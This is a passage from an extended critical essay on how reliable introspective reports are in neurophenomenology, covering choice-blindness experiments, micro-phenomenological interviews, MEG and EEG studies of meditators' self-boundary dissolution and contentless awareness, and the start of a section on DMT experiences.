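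Hope might account for improvement in a treatment trial, while in a study of experience, expectations might shape what participants report. A participant who knows she has taken a psychedelic also knows, from books, friends or the consent form, what people are supposed to experience on one. Comparing several doses helps somewhat, because a feature that grows steadily with the dose is harder to attribute to expectation alone. But people can often feel how strong a dose is, and may expect more from a stronger one. Better control groups won't fully solve this, so researchers could also record what participants expect before the session and have someone who doesn't know the dose conduct and code the interviews, though an interviewer will probably guess it from the first few answers.

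## Can people describe their own experience accurately?

A report can be sincere, detailed and consistent and still be wrong. Suppose a woman says after a job interview that she felt anxious all morning. She may have mistaken a feeling closer to excitement for anxiety. She may have become anxious only in the last ten minutes and misremembered the rest. Checking every so often whether she was anxious may have made her anxious. Or she may have picked up the word "anxious" from a friend, and would have described the same morning differently a year earlier.

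If someone says she was anxious because she drank too much coffee, she is reporting a feeling and also making a claim about its cause. She has no special access to what caffeine does to her, so she could be right about the anxiety and wrong about the coffee. Much of the best-known evidence against trusting people's reports concerns their claims about causes, whereas neurophenomenologists mostly want to know what an experience was like.

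### Images, dreams and playing cards

The introspectionist laboratories disagreed about what thinking is like. Titchener's observers at Cornell found mental images or bodily sensations in every thought, but those at Würzburg didn't. This disagreement led the behaviourist John B. Watson to conclude that psychologists should study behaviour instead.

*On the possibility and reality of introspection* (Bitbol and Petitmengin, 2013) cites later work suggesting that the observers disagreed much less than the researchers who employed them. Observers in both laboratories described vague, elusive processes that seemed to hold the whole meaning of a situation at once, and the researchers then interpreted these descriptions to fit their own theories. If so, the observers may have been fairly accurate, and the problem may have been the terms borrowed from theory. This is only partly reassuring, because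 the researchers wanted to know whether all thoughts contain images, and the reports couldn't answer that question.

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues in *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection* (2008) that people are often wrong about the experience they are having right now, even when they attend carefully. Many people think they see a wide area clearly all at once, but if you stare straight ahead and slowly bring a playing card in from the side, you can't tell its suit until it is almost in front of you. Schwitzgebel has also written that Americans in the 1950s commonly said they dreamed in black and white, while people before and since have mostly said they dream in colour. Either dreams lost their colour for a few decades, or many people were wrong about a basic feature of their dreams, perhaps because they had films and photographs in mind.

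These examples can't be dismissed as mistakes about causes, but it is easy to overstate how badly people describe their experience. In 1960 George Sperling briefly showed people a grid of letters. They said they had seen all of it but could name only about four letters, so they seemed to be overestimating what they saw. When Sperling instead signalled which row to report after the letters had gone, people could name most of the letters in whichever row he picked. So most of the grid must have been available to them for a moment. Bitbol and Petitmengin point out that people's claim to have seen the whole grid looked false until Sperling asked a question narrow enough for them to answer.

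### Reasons for choices people didn't make

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson collected experiments in which something influenced people without their realising it. In one, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to prefer the pair on the far right. When asked why, they talked about the stockings, and nobody mentioned the position. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people have little or no direct access to their higher mental processes, and that they explain their own behaviour much as an onlooker would, using general ideas about why people act.

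Nisbett and Wilson thought people could know the contents of their minds, such as what they feel, but not the processes that lead to a judgement or a choice. So their conclusion gives much more reason to doubt a meditator's explanation of why her thoughts stopped than her statement that they did.

The stockings experiment also reveals little about any one shopper, since the effect of position appears only in the group. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) tested individuals in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive one. Sometimes the experimenter handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons. In three of the 15 rounds, he used a card trick to hand over the other photograph.

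People noticed the swap immediately in 46 of 354 swapped trials, or 13%. Counting what they said afterwards, they caught no more than 26%. The similarity of the two faces made no difference. People who could look for as long as they wanted did somewhat better, but most still missed the swap. Johansson and colleagues call this choice blindness.

Most people then explained the choice they hadn't made. Some cited features that only the wrong face had, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde woman. A few gave their original reason, such as the woman's smile, even though the woman in the swapped photo wasn't smiling. Raters who didn't know which reports followed a swap found those reports just as detailed, emotional and confident as the others.

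*How something can be said about telling more than we can know* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2006) presents choice blindness as a continuation of Nisbett and Wilson's work. Choice blindness shows that confidence and detail are poor signs of truth. It doesn't show that people also invented their reasons when the faces weren't swapped, although Johansson and colleagues raise the suspicion. Nobody asked the participants what looking at the faces had been like.

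There is also some doubt about how blind they were. According to The Psychologist, Johansson said that interviews afterwards had confirmed the effect, and that people weren't merely afraid to speak up. But *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) reports that people often didn't speak up in two computer versions of the task. In the first, 41 people chose between colour photographs, and the computer swapped eight of their choices. They objected to 56% of the swaps at the time. When the experimenters later revealed the trick and asked which pictures had been swapped, people identified 83% of the swaps they had let pass. Ten people had said nothing throughout, and nine of them explained that they had thought the swaps were part of the experiment.

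In the second experiment, which used black-and-white faces, 23 people objected to 60% of the swaps but later identified only 29% of those they had let pass. They may have missed the rest, but the memory test probably failed to catch some swaps they had noticed, because they could identify only about half of the ones they had objected to. Their pupils also widened after swaps they didn't mention, although pupils might respond to a surprise that never becomes conscious. We can't infer from these results how many people noticed the card trick, because someone at a computer can blame a wrong key, which isn't possible when a person hands you a photograph. The results do show that a person who plays along with a false choice may know what she really chose.

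### Adding an interview

Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013), in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, repeated the card trick to test whether a micro-phenomenological interview would help. The participants were 30 management and engineering students with no training in the method. As in the original, each made 15 choices with no time limit, and the experimenter swapped three of them.

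After two of the swaps, the experimenter handed over the photograph and asked why the student had chosen it. After the other swap, he handed it over face down and interviewed the student for 17 to 45 minutes. He brought the student back to the moment of choosing and never asked why they had chosen it. The student turned the photograph over only after the interview. The interview sometimes followed the first swap and sometimes a later one.

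Students detected 80% of the swaps after an interview and 33% after the ordinary question. The second figure is close to the 36% that Johansson's team had found when people could look as long as they wanted. The totals hide a difference in when the students noticed:

| | After an interview | After the ordinary question |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed on seeing the photograph | 8 | 5 |
| Clearly identified it around the time the trick was revealed | 9 | 4 |
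| Gave weaker signs of having noticed | 3 | 7 |
| Didn't notice | 5 | 32 |
| Total swaps | 25 | 48 |

This result is striking because the interviewed students had to remember the faces for much longer. It shows that people who give a false account of a choice may still have the memory they need to correct it. Petitmengin and colleagues suggest that the ordinary question leads people to justify choosing the face in front of them, so they never try to remember the earlier one.

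It is less clear that the interview method caused the improvement. Students who were interviewed recalled the faces before they saw the wrong one, while the others saw the wrong one from the start. Hiding the photograph for a minute and asking people to picture the face might work nearly as well. The experimenter also knew about the swap. Petitmengin and colleagues reply that his job was to help people remember, and that the transcripts show he never described the faces. A student who learns that some photographs were swapped might well also suspect the one that led to a half-hour conversation. One of the sample answers in the paper is "This was when you asked me a lot of questions". The fairest comparison is therefore probably the top row, 32% against 10%, which still favours the interview but is based on only 13 detections.

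Petitmengin and colleagues also conclude that the students' descriptions of *how* they chose were reliable. This is a much bigger claim, because detecting a swap only requires remembering a face. The interviews produced about 2,900 words on average, compared with 208 for the ordinary question. Students said that they had zoomed in on a mouth, laid one face over the other like tracing paper, or imagined saying hello to the woman and waited to see how she would react. One student, who had chosen in two seconds, described moving from the hair and forehead to the eyes and jaw, and wondering whether the light came from the sun or a lamp. He may have done all of this in those two seconds, or some of it during the 17 minutes of questions. Petitmengin and colleagues suggest checking such accounts against recordings of eye movements, which would be a good test.

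Petitmengin and colleagues do have one check on the descriptions, which is how long each choice took. Students who described a choice as immediate had taken 1.2 seconds on average, and those who said they had trouble deciding had taken 4.5 seconds. But three of the students who missed the swap had given particularly rich and consistent descriptions. Petitmengin and colleagues still think these were authentic. They point out that the students who missed the swap had relied on the feeling each face gave them, and so may never have had a clear picture of the face to compare. That is plausible, but it means that the swap doesn't test the descriptions, since it can only count in their favour.

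### Dennett's way around the problem

In *Consciousness Explained* (1991), Daniel Dennett set out a way to use people's reports of their experience without first deciding whether they are accurate. He called it heterophenomenology, the study of another person's experience from outside. The researcher records what people say, interprets it as an expression of their beliefs, and compiles an account of how things seem to them. This account is like the world of a novel, which a reader can describe correctly without believing in it. The researcher then looks for what in the brain or the surroundings explains those beliefs.

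When the woman on retreat says she was aware without being aware of anything, a heterophenomenologist accepts that this is how it seems to her, and that a theory has to explain why. The explanation may be that she really was in such a state, or that something else led her to believe she was.

Dennett could accept most laboratory work in neurophenomenology. In the three-dimensional picture experiment, for example, "ready" only had to predict something about the brain or the response time. He could also welcome training and long interviews, since they give the researcher more beliefs to explain. Neurophenomenologists also claim that an experience can contain more than the person yet believes about it. Lutz and Thompson hold that people live through some states before they can think or talk about them, and that practice can make these states available for report. The cyclist with epilepsy first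 described a sensation in her chest, then said it had risen from her stomach. Petitmengin would say that she had discovered something about the original experience, whereas Dennett would say that she had a new belief about it and that there might be no further fact about which description was right.

This makes neurophenomenologists less trusting than Dennett in one respect. He treats people as the final authority on how things seem to them, while Petitmengin and colleagues say that we can misinterpret even that. Schwitzgebel also thinks Dennett trusts people too much on this. To show that later descriptions are discoveries, neurophenomenologists would need cases in which the fuller report predicts something about the original moment that the first report didn't. A brain recording that showed a change at the time the cyclist now says the feeling was in her stomach would be a good start.

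### Doing without a hidden original

Bitbol and Petitmengin defend introspection by arguing that its critics misunderstand it. Auguste Comte objected in 1830 that a thinker can't split in two, with one half reasoning while the other watches. They reply that introspection means widening attention to take in what usually stays at its edge, rather than adding a second act of watching, much as an astronomer looking at a planet can also notice that the telescope is shaking.

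Critics say that attention, memory and language all distort an experience. Bitbol and Petitmengin reply that nobody can call a report distorted without some access to the undistorted experience, and that the only access anyone has is through more reflection. Even the person herself can't compare the two directly, because comparing them is a new experience. Bitbol and Petitmengin draw an analogy with quantum mechanics. Physicists at first described measurement as disturbing a particle, but Niels Bohr came to think that the measuring arrangement helps define what is measured, so there is no undisturbed result to ask about.

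They therefore judge a report mainly by how the person produced it and by how well it fits together and agrees with other people's reports and experimental results. An interviewer looks for signs that the person is in contact with the experience, such as speaking more slowly and looking away. They argue that measurements in physics need something similar. A meter reading is also somebody's report of what she saw, and people agree about it because the categories are coarse enough that people are unlikely to get them wrong.

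The last point is a good one, but it favours short reports with coarse categories over the detailed ones Bitbol and Petitmengin want. The signs of contact are also uncertain, since people also look into space when they make things up. *The lived experience of remembering a 'good' interview* (2023) adds that micro-phenomenology researchers judge an interview partly by the connection between interviewer and interviewee, but the two can get on very well and still arrive at a false description.

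Coherence is more useful when a report also agrees with evidence from outside the interview. A false story can be consistent, as the choice-blindness reports show, but it is less likely to match response times or a brain recording. Such comparisons therefore give researchers indirect evidence about the original experience. Bitbol and Petitmengin partly accept this, since they allow that interviews can bring a report closer to the experience it describes and cite the 80% detection rate as evidence. The comparison with physics is weaker, because physicists could reasonably stop asking about the undisturbed particle only once their theory predicted measurements extremely well, and introspective reports have no such record.

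Like Bitbol's later account of knowledge, the defence makes it harder for him to claim that contentless awareness was there before a meditator attended to it.

### Recovering an experience or building one

Thompson objects that practitioners of the micro-phenomenological interview wrongly assume a person can recapture or re-enact a past experience. He thinks she is constructing a new one, though it may be worth having. He prefers the method Høffding and Martiny describe in *Framing a phenomenological interview*, which they developed through research on musicians absorbed in playing and on people with cerebral palsy. They accept from the outset that interviewer and interviewee produce the description together.

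Their interviewer learns about the person's life beforehand, often by spending time with her, and then helps her describe an experience in detail, which she can do without training. People with cerebral palsy, for instance, often describe their experience in the terms their doctors and therapists use, so the interviewer has to keep asking what it is like. The researcher draws the theoretical conclusions in a separate step. For example, a musician describes what happened on stage, and the researcher decides that her sense of being in control had changed.

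Høffding, Martiny and Roepstorff (2021), in *Can we trust the phenomenological interview?*, share Thompson's worry about re-enactment. Petitmengin says that a past situation can become more present to someone than the room she is sitting in. They reply that she can perceive only the room, and that the rest is memory and imagination. But they also think it goes too far to say that an interview simply creates an experience, because two interviews about the same concert would then concern two different experiences, and neither description could be more accurate than the other. They take a middle view, in which part of the experience belongs to the concert and part takes shape when the musician describes it.

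This seems right, and it creates a particular problem for neurophenomenology. A brain recording made during the concert can only correspond to what happened then. If a feature took shape in the interview, a researcher who looks for it in the recording will either find nothing or match it to something irrelevant. Høffding and Martiny's method is more open about the interviewer's influence, but it gives researchers no better way to tell which features came from the concert and which from the interview.

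Høffding and colleagues argue that a sceptic who rejects all their answers has to doubt conscious experience in general, which would undermine science too. But a sceptic can hold a less extreme view. Schwitzgebel, for example, wrote in 2002 that researchers should give up methods that depend "too trustingly" on introspection, which is compatible with using it carefully.

### Which reports have earned trust?

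People's reports seem most accurate when someone has been able to check them. Wundt's observers were reasonably accurate about how long a stimulus lasted, how strong it was and whether two things happened together. The students' sense of whether a choice had been easy matched the time they took. Høffding and colleagues also mention that some people with epilepsy became better at anticipating their seizures after Petitmengin's interviews, which is hard to explain if they had only learned to give a more convincing account. These reports concern simple features, or events that happen often enough for a person to learn from them.

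Even simple reports of experience have gaps. In a 2008 experiment that Bitbol and Petitmengin cite as a success, people estimated how long they had spent on a task. But when two tasks overlapped, people failed to notice how long the second one was delayed, which is why the paper's title begins *Limits on Introspection*. Long descriptions of a single past moment have been checked much less. They are useful for finding out what to measure next, but a researcher shouldn't accept every detail just because the interview went well. Explanations of what caused an experience deserve the least trust, unless other evidence supports them.

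Lutz and Thompson argue that people differ in how well they observe their own experience and that training can improve this ability. As with Varela's phenomenological training, it is hard to tell better observation from shared habits. Frith (2014) argues similarly in *Action agency and responsibility* that, when people give reasons for their actions, growing up in a culture creates consensus about what causes behaviour, "but not necessarily accuracy".

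Some of Titchener's exercises avoided this problem. When two loud notes sound together, a listener can sometimes hear a faint third note, whose frequency is the difference between the other two. Notes of 1,000 and 1,200 cycles a second produce one of 200. Beginners often miss it, but a teacher can calculate its pitch and tell whether a student has learned to hear it or is only saying so. Schwitzgebel discusses these exercises and cautiously defends introspective training.

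Results from meditators are mixed. In 2008 Sahib Khalsa and colleagues found that experienced meditators were no better than other people at detecting their own heartbeats, though they rated their own performance higher. In 2012 Kieran Fox and colleagues found that experienced meditators judged the sensitivity of different parts of their bodies more accurately than beginners did. So training can probably improve accuracy about some things, but it can raise confidence without improving accuracy. After the 2013 interviews, students were no better at spotting later swaps without an interviewer's help.

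For many altered states, researchers have nothing like the third note to check a report against, so they rely mostly on agreement between reports. That agreement is stronger evidence when it comes from people who learned different descriptions of the state, or none, than when it comes from students of the same teacher.

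## What have studies of meditation found?

Some experienced meditators can enter an unusual state on request, leave it, and describe it a few minutes later. The change that researchers have studied most thoroughly this way is the loss of the felt boundary between oneself and the world. Aviva Berkovich-Ohana's group in Israel has studied it for more than a decade. *The Hitchhiker’s Guide to Neurophenomenology* (Berkovich-Ohana, Dor-Ziderman and colleagues, 2020) uses it as the main example. The group records brain activity with magnetoencephalography (MEG), which detects the faint magnetic fields that active neurons produce.

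### Losing the boundary between self and world

In *Mindfulness-induced selflessness* (2013), Dor-Ziderman, Berkovich-Ohana and colleagues tested 12 people who practised Vipassana, a Buddhist form of mindfulness meditation, and had meditated for 11,225 hours on average. Each spent three 30-second periods in each of three states. In the first, they thought about what characterised them. In the second, they attended to what was happening to them at that moment. In the third, they did the same while trying not to be "in the center".

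Fast gamma rhythms weakened at the front of the brain between the first state and the second. Slower beta rhythms (13 to 25 cycles a second) weakened between the second and the third, in a network that included parts of the parietal lobes, towards the back of the head. The meditators did not all describe the third state in the same way. One said that the self had fallen out of the picture and the experience "had no address". Another described witnessing sounds and bodily sensations, which seems to imply that somebody was still watching. When the researchers grouped the recordings by such descriptions, they linked loss of the sense of self to weaker beta activity in the right inferior parietal lobule. With only 12 people, the groups were tiny, so this result was mainly a reason to do further research.

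Dor-Ziderman, Ataria and colleagues (2016), in *Self-specific processing in the meditating brain*, studied one expert, the meditation teacher Stephen Fulder, who is also an author of the paper. He was 64 and had practised for about 40 years. He could produce an ordinary sense of boundary, a weakened one or none at all, for a minute each. In interviews before the recording, the researchers identified nine features of his experience that gradually faded as the boundary weakened, including his sense of time, of location and of owning his body.

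Because the change was gradual, the researchers looked for brain activity that rose or fell steadily across all three states. Beta activity fell at each step, most clearly at 27 cycles a second. The fall was strongest around the temporo-parietal junction, a region at the side of the head that helps people feel located in their bodies. It also appeared in parietal areas on the brain's midline. Fulder always produced the states in the same order, so the fall might only have reflected him settling down, but an analysis by order of recording suggested otherwise.

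The researchers then ran the same analysis on ten other meditators, and again only beta activity fell steadily. They call this a partial validation. The word "partial" is fair because the recordings came from the 2013 experiment, in which the team had already found that beta activity fell.

Even in the third state, Fulder had a faint sense of his body and of touching and being touched. Merleau-Ponty developed his idea of flesh from this relation between touching and being touched. So a person can lose the boundary, or even the self, and still be aware of something.

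### What the interviews added

The group's largest experiment involved 46 meditators with between 115 and nearly 25,000 hours of experience. Fulder developed and led a three-week training for them, with a full-day workshop, two afternoon sessions and recorded instructions for practice at home. In the MEG scanner, they alternated every minute between dissolving their boundaries and deliberately maintaining them, spending five minutes on each in total, with periods of rest as a further comparison. Rest alone would have been a poor comparison because it differs from meditation in many ways, and experienced meditators may go on meditating when told to rest.

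The interviews took place the same day and lasted about half an hour. Two raters coded each interview, and their agreement averaged 0.69 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The coded descriptions appeared in *Self-Boundary Dissolution in Meditation* three years before the main brain results, which makes it less likely that anyone shaped the categories to fit the brain recordings.

In a preregistered study, *Suspending the Embodied Self in Meditation Attenuates Beta Oscillations*, Trautwein, Schweitzer and colleagues (2024) found that high-beta activity fell during dissolution in frontal and parietal areas and in the posterior medial cortex, a region towards the back of the brain's midline. The posterior medial drop came from the subgroup of meditators who described radical changes in their interviews, such as no longer being the one acting and no longer having a point of view located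 anywhere. Across the whole group, the changes in brain activity tracked the depth of dissolution in the interviews, but not the meditators' answers to standard questionnaires.

This is probably the best evidence so far that detailed reports can help neuroscience in ways that quick ones can't. Without the interviews, the researchers would have attributed the posterior medial change to the instruction "dissolve your boundaries", when many people who followed that instruction didn't show the change. But the brain changes were also larger in people who had meditated for longer. Long practice might separately produce deeper experiences and different brain activity, and comparing people with each other can't rule that out.

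### How large is the effect, and what is it an effect of?

Schweitzer, Trautwein and colleagues (2024), in *Meditation-Induced Self-Boundary Flexibility and Prosociality*, retested 33 of the 46 participants up to a year later and saw beta activity fall again. Average power on their scale was 26.7 at rest, 26.2 when people maintained their boundaries and 25.0 when they dissolved them. That last drop is only about 4%, but it was consistent enough across people to make the overall difference between conditions statistically large. The size of that difference is probably overestimated, because the researchers measured power only where both sessions had already shown a significant drop. The drop peaked over the somatosensory cortex in the first session and further forward in the second, although the difference between sessions was not statistically significant.

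In *Decoding the Self*, Röhr, Atad and colleagues (2025) used the 41 complete sets of the same recordings to ask whether a computer could tell from a few seconds of brain activity if someone was dissolving their boundaries. They trained a program on part of each person's recording and tested it on the rest. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

| What the program used | Dissolving vs. rest | Dissolving vs. maintaining |
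|---|---|---|
| Beta activity around 27 cycles a second | 54% | 51% (not reliably above chance) |
| Complexity of the signal | 64% | 54% |

Complexity, here the number of distinct patterns in a signal, did better than beta activity, but researchers could not use either to tell with any confidence what a meditator was experiencing at a given moment. These results are compatible with the earlier ones, because a small shift can be consistent when researchers average several hundred seconds from each person and still be lost in the noise of a single second. The program was also no more accurate for meditators whose interviews suggested deeper dissolution, which is harder to reconcile with the earlier results. Röhr and colleagues suggest that combining signals from the whole brain may have hidden the local effect that researchers had found using the interviews.

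It is also unclear whether the beta drop reflects the change in the sense of self or a reduction in effort. To maintain their boundaries, 38 of the 46 participants moved their attention around the sensations in their bodies, and most controlled their attention continuously. To dissolve their boundaries, they tended to let go. *The Neuroscience of Religious and Spiritual Practices* (2026), a systematic review, describes brain-scanning work in which activity in the posterior cingulate, part of the posterior medial cortex, fell during effortless awareness and rose when people tried to control their minds.

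Berkovich-Ohana's group could answer that effort helps keep the boundary in place, since in their interviews letting go seemed to deepen the dissolution. That may be right, but to test it they would need people who let go while their boundaries stay intact. They may already have some, because thirteen of the meditators maintained their boundaries without continuously controlling their attention. The team could check whether beta activity was already low in those people.

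Tirumalasetti (2026), in *Who am I?*, criticises the comparison for similar reasons and suggests a different practice. In self-inquiry, a method from the Hindu tradition of Advaita Vedanta, a person notices a thought, asks to whom it has arisen, answers "to me", asks "Who am I?" and then holds her attention on the feeling of being an "I". Practitioners say that this feeling eventually dissolves. Researchers could compare the last step with the first, since the two differ mainly in what the person attends to. The paper is a proposal and contains no new data. Tirumalasetti acknowledges that the last step is harder and always comes later, so effort and fatigue could again affect the comparison.

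All these recordings come from one research group and a few sets of people. Most of the 46 belonged to the circle of the Israel Insight Society, which Fulder founded. He had helped to describe how a boundary dissolves, and he then taught the participants how to dissolve it. He is also an author of the interview study and of both 2024 papers about them. The participants were volunteers who had all attended at least one retreat, so people who had tried meditation and got nothing from it were probably missing. A study by a laboratory with no connection to Fulder, working with meditators from another tradition, would be a much better test than another analysis of the same recordings.

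Shared beliefs didn't determine every result, though. Schweitzer and colleagues found that meditators with a larger beta drop did no better on tests of empathy, prejudice and recognising emotions, and were worse at recognising negative emotions. The researchers had expected them to do better, in line with Buddhist sources that say loosening one's fixed view of the self makes a person more compassionate.

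### Awareness with almost nothing in it

Bitbol's argument requires states in which awareness remains after thinking and object-directedness fall away, not just states in which a boundary is missing. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger has made the most sustained attempt to study such states without adopting any tradition's metaphysics. He calls the experience of pure awareness "minimal phenomenal experience", the simplest form that consciousness can take. He hypothesizes that the brain keeps a model of how awake it is, and that this model normally goes unnoticed among everything else a person experiences. On his account, the woman on retreat was experiencing only her own wakefulness.

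Alex Gamma and Metzinger published a survey of experiences of pure awareness in 2021. Meditators chose one such experience and answered 92 questions about it on sliding scales. Of 3,627 responses, 1,403 were usable. They found that the answers fell into 12 groups, with names such as "Wakeful Presence", "Luminosity" and "Peace, Bliss and Silence". Together these groups accounted for 44% of the variation in the answers.

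The survey is valuable because it shows how varied these experiences are. Many people who say they have known pure awareness also describe peace or light, so the awareness they call "pure" often includes very little else rather than nothing else. But the survey was open only to people who already thought they had had such an experience, most respondents practised Vipassana or Zen, and the questions gave them the vocabulary. It also included no brain recordings, so there was no independent way to check whether two people with similar answers had been in the same state.

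Researchers also disagree about whether pure awareness has an object. In their review *Mindfulness, cognition, and long-term meditators*, Ehmann, Sezer and colleagues (2025) say that a subtle division between awareness and its object remains in what they call pure consciousness events, because the meditator is aware of consciousness itself. They think the division disappears only in a further state, when awareness is aware of itself without treating itself as an object. It isn't obvious how an interviewer could tell the two states apart, since someone who says "there was only awareness" might mean either.

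Brain recordings can help answer the simpler question of whether people in such a state have just dozed off. *Decreased electrophysiological activity represents the conscious state of emptiness in meditation* (2014) reports on 30 highly experienced meditators who tried to enter a state of "thoughtless emptiness" while electrodes recorded their brain activity. Their slow rhythms (delta and theta) and beta rhythms were weaker than when they rested with their eyes closed. Sleepiness usually strengthens the slow rhythms, so this is decent evidence against dozing. The recordings are much weaker evidence that the meditators' minds were empty, since they show only what happened when the meditators *tried* to empty them. Scalp electrodes also pick up muscle activity in the beta range, so a very relaxed face could account for some of the drop in beta. High-density EEG recordings of a similar state,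 "pure presence", have since become part of the debate over integrated information theory.

### Absorption and cessation

In deep absorption, which Buddhists call *jhana*, a meditator concentrates on one thing, such as the breath, until it takes up nearly all of her attention. Chowdhury, Bianciardi and colleagues (2025) studied one expert meditator in this state with EEG and a very powerful MRI scanner. Activity across the brain became much more tightly connected, and the usual division into separate networks broke down. EEG rhythms weakened across a wide range of frequencies, and the signal became more complex.

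Repeated recordings of one expert can show that a pattern is stable in that person, but not that it occurs in other people during absorption. The rise in complexity also isn't specific to absorption. Röhr and colleagues report it for boundary dissolution and cite similar results for psychedelics, while complexity falls in ordinary sleep and under anaesthesia. So the measure may distinguish vivid or unusual states from unconsciousness but reveal little about what any of them is like.

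Some advanced meditators report cessations, in which consciousness stops altogether for a moment and then starts again. This differs from contentless awareness, in which people report that they were aware but that there was nothing to be aware of. People describe both as "nothing", so the two are easy to confuse, and a researcher who grouped them together would be averaging data from an experience with data from a period without any.

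The best-known recordings again come from one person, with more than 23,000 hours of practice, who had 37 cessations over 29 EEG sessions. Alpha activity, a rhythm of roughly 10 cycles a second prominent in relaxed wakefulness, began to weaken about 40 seconds before a cessation and was lowest just after it. Theta activity rose a little, while delta and beta activity didn't change reliably. A separate analysis found that distant brain regions became less coordinated in the alpha band from about 21 seconds before the event, and that coordination returned over the next 40 seconds.

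The meditator's brain activity was therefore changing well before the gap, so it's unlikely that she invented the cessations afterwards. But weaker alpha and slightly stronger theta activity also occur when people fall asleep. The lack of extra delta activity is evidence against deep sleep, but it doesn't rule out that she briefly began to fall asleep. The recordings also can't show that experience stopped, because she would have reported the same gap if she had gone on having experiences but stored no memory of them.

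### Awareness in dreamless sleep

Bitbol takes the opposite claim, that awareness can continue when a person seems unconscious, from Thompson's book. In 1997 Lynne Mason and colleagues recorded the sleep of 11 long-term practitioners of Transcendental Meditation, a technique based on repeating a mantra, who said they stayed aware while asleep. In deep sleep they had the usual slow delta waves, but also more activity between theta and alpha than short-term practitioners and people who didn't meditate. One might expect this mixture if something like quiet wakefulness continued during sleep. However, the researchers worked at a university founded by the movement's leader. The practitioners also described their nights only in general terms, and nobody woke them during the unusual activity to ask what they were experiencing.

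In 2013 Fabio Ferrarelli and colleagues found that experienced Buddhist meditators had more gamma activity towards the back of the head during non-REM sleep than non-meditators did. The difference was larger in those with more hours of practice. The researchers did not compare the recordings with reports of awareness, so the extra activity could be a lasting effect of training that the sleeper never notices.

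In 2022, Adriana Alcaraz-Sánchez and colleagues interviewed 18 people in detail about being aware in sleep without an ordinary object, but made no sleep recordings. They found 12 experiences with a phase that people described as "nothingness". People saw nothing and felt no body during this phase, but they usually still had a sense of being located somewhere, and the phase was mildly pleasant. As in Gamma and Metzinger's survey, experiences described as "nothing" still had some content.

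The philosopher Jennifer Windt, the dream researcher Tore Nielsen and Thompson argued in 2016 that scientists have been too quick to treat dreamless sleep as a single, unconscious state. A sleeper who isn't dreaming may still be thinking, feeling an aching leg or hearing the fridge. Some sleepers may be in a state with no self and no particular content, but a report of being aware without dreaming doesn't establish this, because someone who had only heard the fridge could give the same report.

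### What is there to remember?

Almost everything known about these states comes from people describing them afterwards. Ordinarily, when someone remembers an event, she remembers what happened and that it happened to her. If the woman on retreat had no self and nothing to be aware of, it is unclear what she remembered. Years before his survey, Metzinger pointed out that it seems contradictory to report, from one's own autobiographical memory, a state in which one didn't exist as a self.

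The part about the self has a fairly good answer. The woman's memory could preserve an experience without preserving whose it was, and she could attribute it to herself when she recalls it. Stanley Klein and Shaun Nichols described a man, known as R.B., who after an accident could remember scenes from his own past but for a time didn't feel that they belonged to him. His case shows that a person can remember an experience without a sense that it was theirs, which is enough to remove the contradiction. But it concerns recall, so it doesn't show that people can form memories while they have no sense of self.

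The missing content is harder to deal with. Indian philosophers argued about it for centuries, and Thompson reconstructs the dispute in *Waking, Dreaming, Being*. Someone wakes and says, "I slept well and knew nothing." Advaita Vedanta philosophers treat this as a memory. They argue that people can remember only what they have experienced, so there must have been some awareness during sleep, even if only of not knowing anything. Philosophers of the rival Nyaya school reply that the person infers that she knew nothing, because she feels rested, sees that it is morning and finds no memories of the night.

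The Advaitins reply that failing to remember something doesn't show that one didn't experience it. Someone who has walked through a crowd, for example, can't recall most of the faces. To infer that she knew nothing, the sleeper would need some other evidence that her mind had stopped working, but her only evidence is that she knew nothing, which is what she was trying to establish. This is a good argument if the sleeper has only her own case to go on. But people also watch each other sleep, and learn as children what a night's sleep is supposed to be like. She can use that knowledge without noticing that she is inferring anything.

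Thompson doesn't think the Advaita argument proves that consciousness continues through deep sleep, but he takes seriously the idea that people have some direct sense, on waking, of having just been asleep. This sense could be what Husserl called retention, the continuing awareness of the just-past that lets a listener hear a tune. It would then require no stored content, because the end of sleep would still be present, as just past, in the first moment of waking. Retention might account for the last few seconds of sleep or meditation, but it can't support a claim to have been aware all night.

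Windt suggests that the barest experience in dreamless sleep consists only of a sense of *now* and of time passing. This would give people a little to remember. Researchers could test the idea, because people who report such a state should have some idea of how long it lasted, even without a clock. But a state with a sense of time isn't strictly contentless, and her answer wouldn't cover every case. Fulder was awake when he dissolved his boundaries, and he said that in the deepest state his sense of time disappeared too.

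Another, more ordinary possibility is that a meditator has forgotten a faint dream and is left with only the impression of having been aware. When researchers wake people, they quite often say that they were experiencing something but can't remember what. If the meditator's tradition teaches that pure awareness continues in sleep, she would have a ready description for her impression. Gutland, di Fronso and Schleim (2026), in *Deepening consciousness*, warn about this kind of "smuggling doctrine into description". She wouldn't be lying or even guessing, and an interviewer might find her completely convincing.

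Researchers could try to separate these possibilities by waking experienced meditators at unpredictable times in a room without clocks or daylight. They would immediately ask whether the meditators had been aware of nothing in particular, aware of something they had forgotten, or not aware at all. If the reports were inferences made on waking, they should depend mostly on what the person notices on waking, such as grogginess, and on what she expected. If brain activity in the minute before waking differed between the three answers in the same person, something that happened during sleep must have influenced them. The most informative comparison would be between the first two answers, because lighter sleep alone could make someone more likely to say that she had been aware. The study would need a great many awakenings from experienced meditators, who are rare and would have to sleep well in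 a laboratory.

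## What have studies of psychedelic, out-of-body and near-death experiences found?

Unlike meditation, a psychedelic can transform almost anyone's experience within seconds, at a moment the experimenter chooses. DMT injected into a vein is especially convenient because its effects peak within two or three minutes and largely fade within twenty, so researchers can record the brain throughout and ask about the experience afterwards.

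### The order of events under DMT

*Micro-phenomenology of immersion and perceived presences under DMT*, by James Sanders and colleagues, describes interviews with 23 volunteers who had all taken a psychedelic before. Each received 20 mg of DMT while lying blindfolded in a brain scanner, and rated the strength of the effects once a minute. After the drug wore off, they gave a micro-phenomenological interview, with those ratings as a memory aid.

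Seventeen of the 23 participants described meeting some kind of presence, and these varied widely. One person saw a monkey at least two storeys tall, and another accepted a green drink from aliens at a party. About a quarter of the group felt a presence that they couldn't see, hear or touch.

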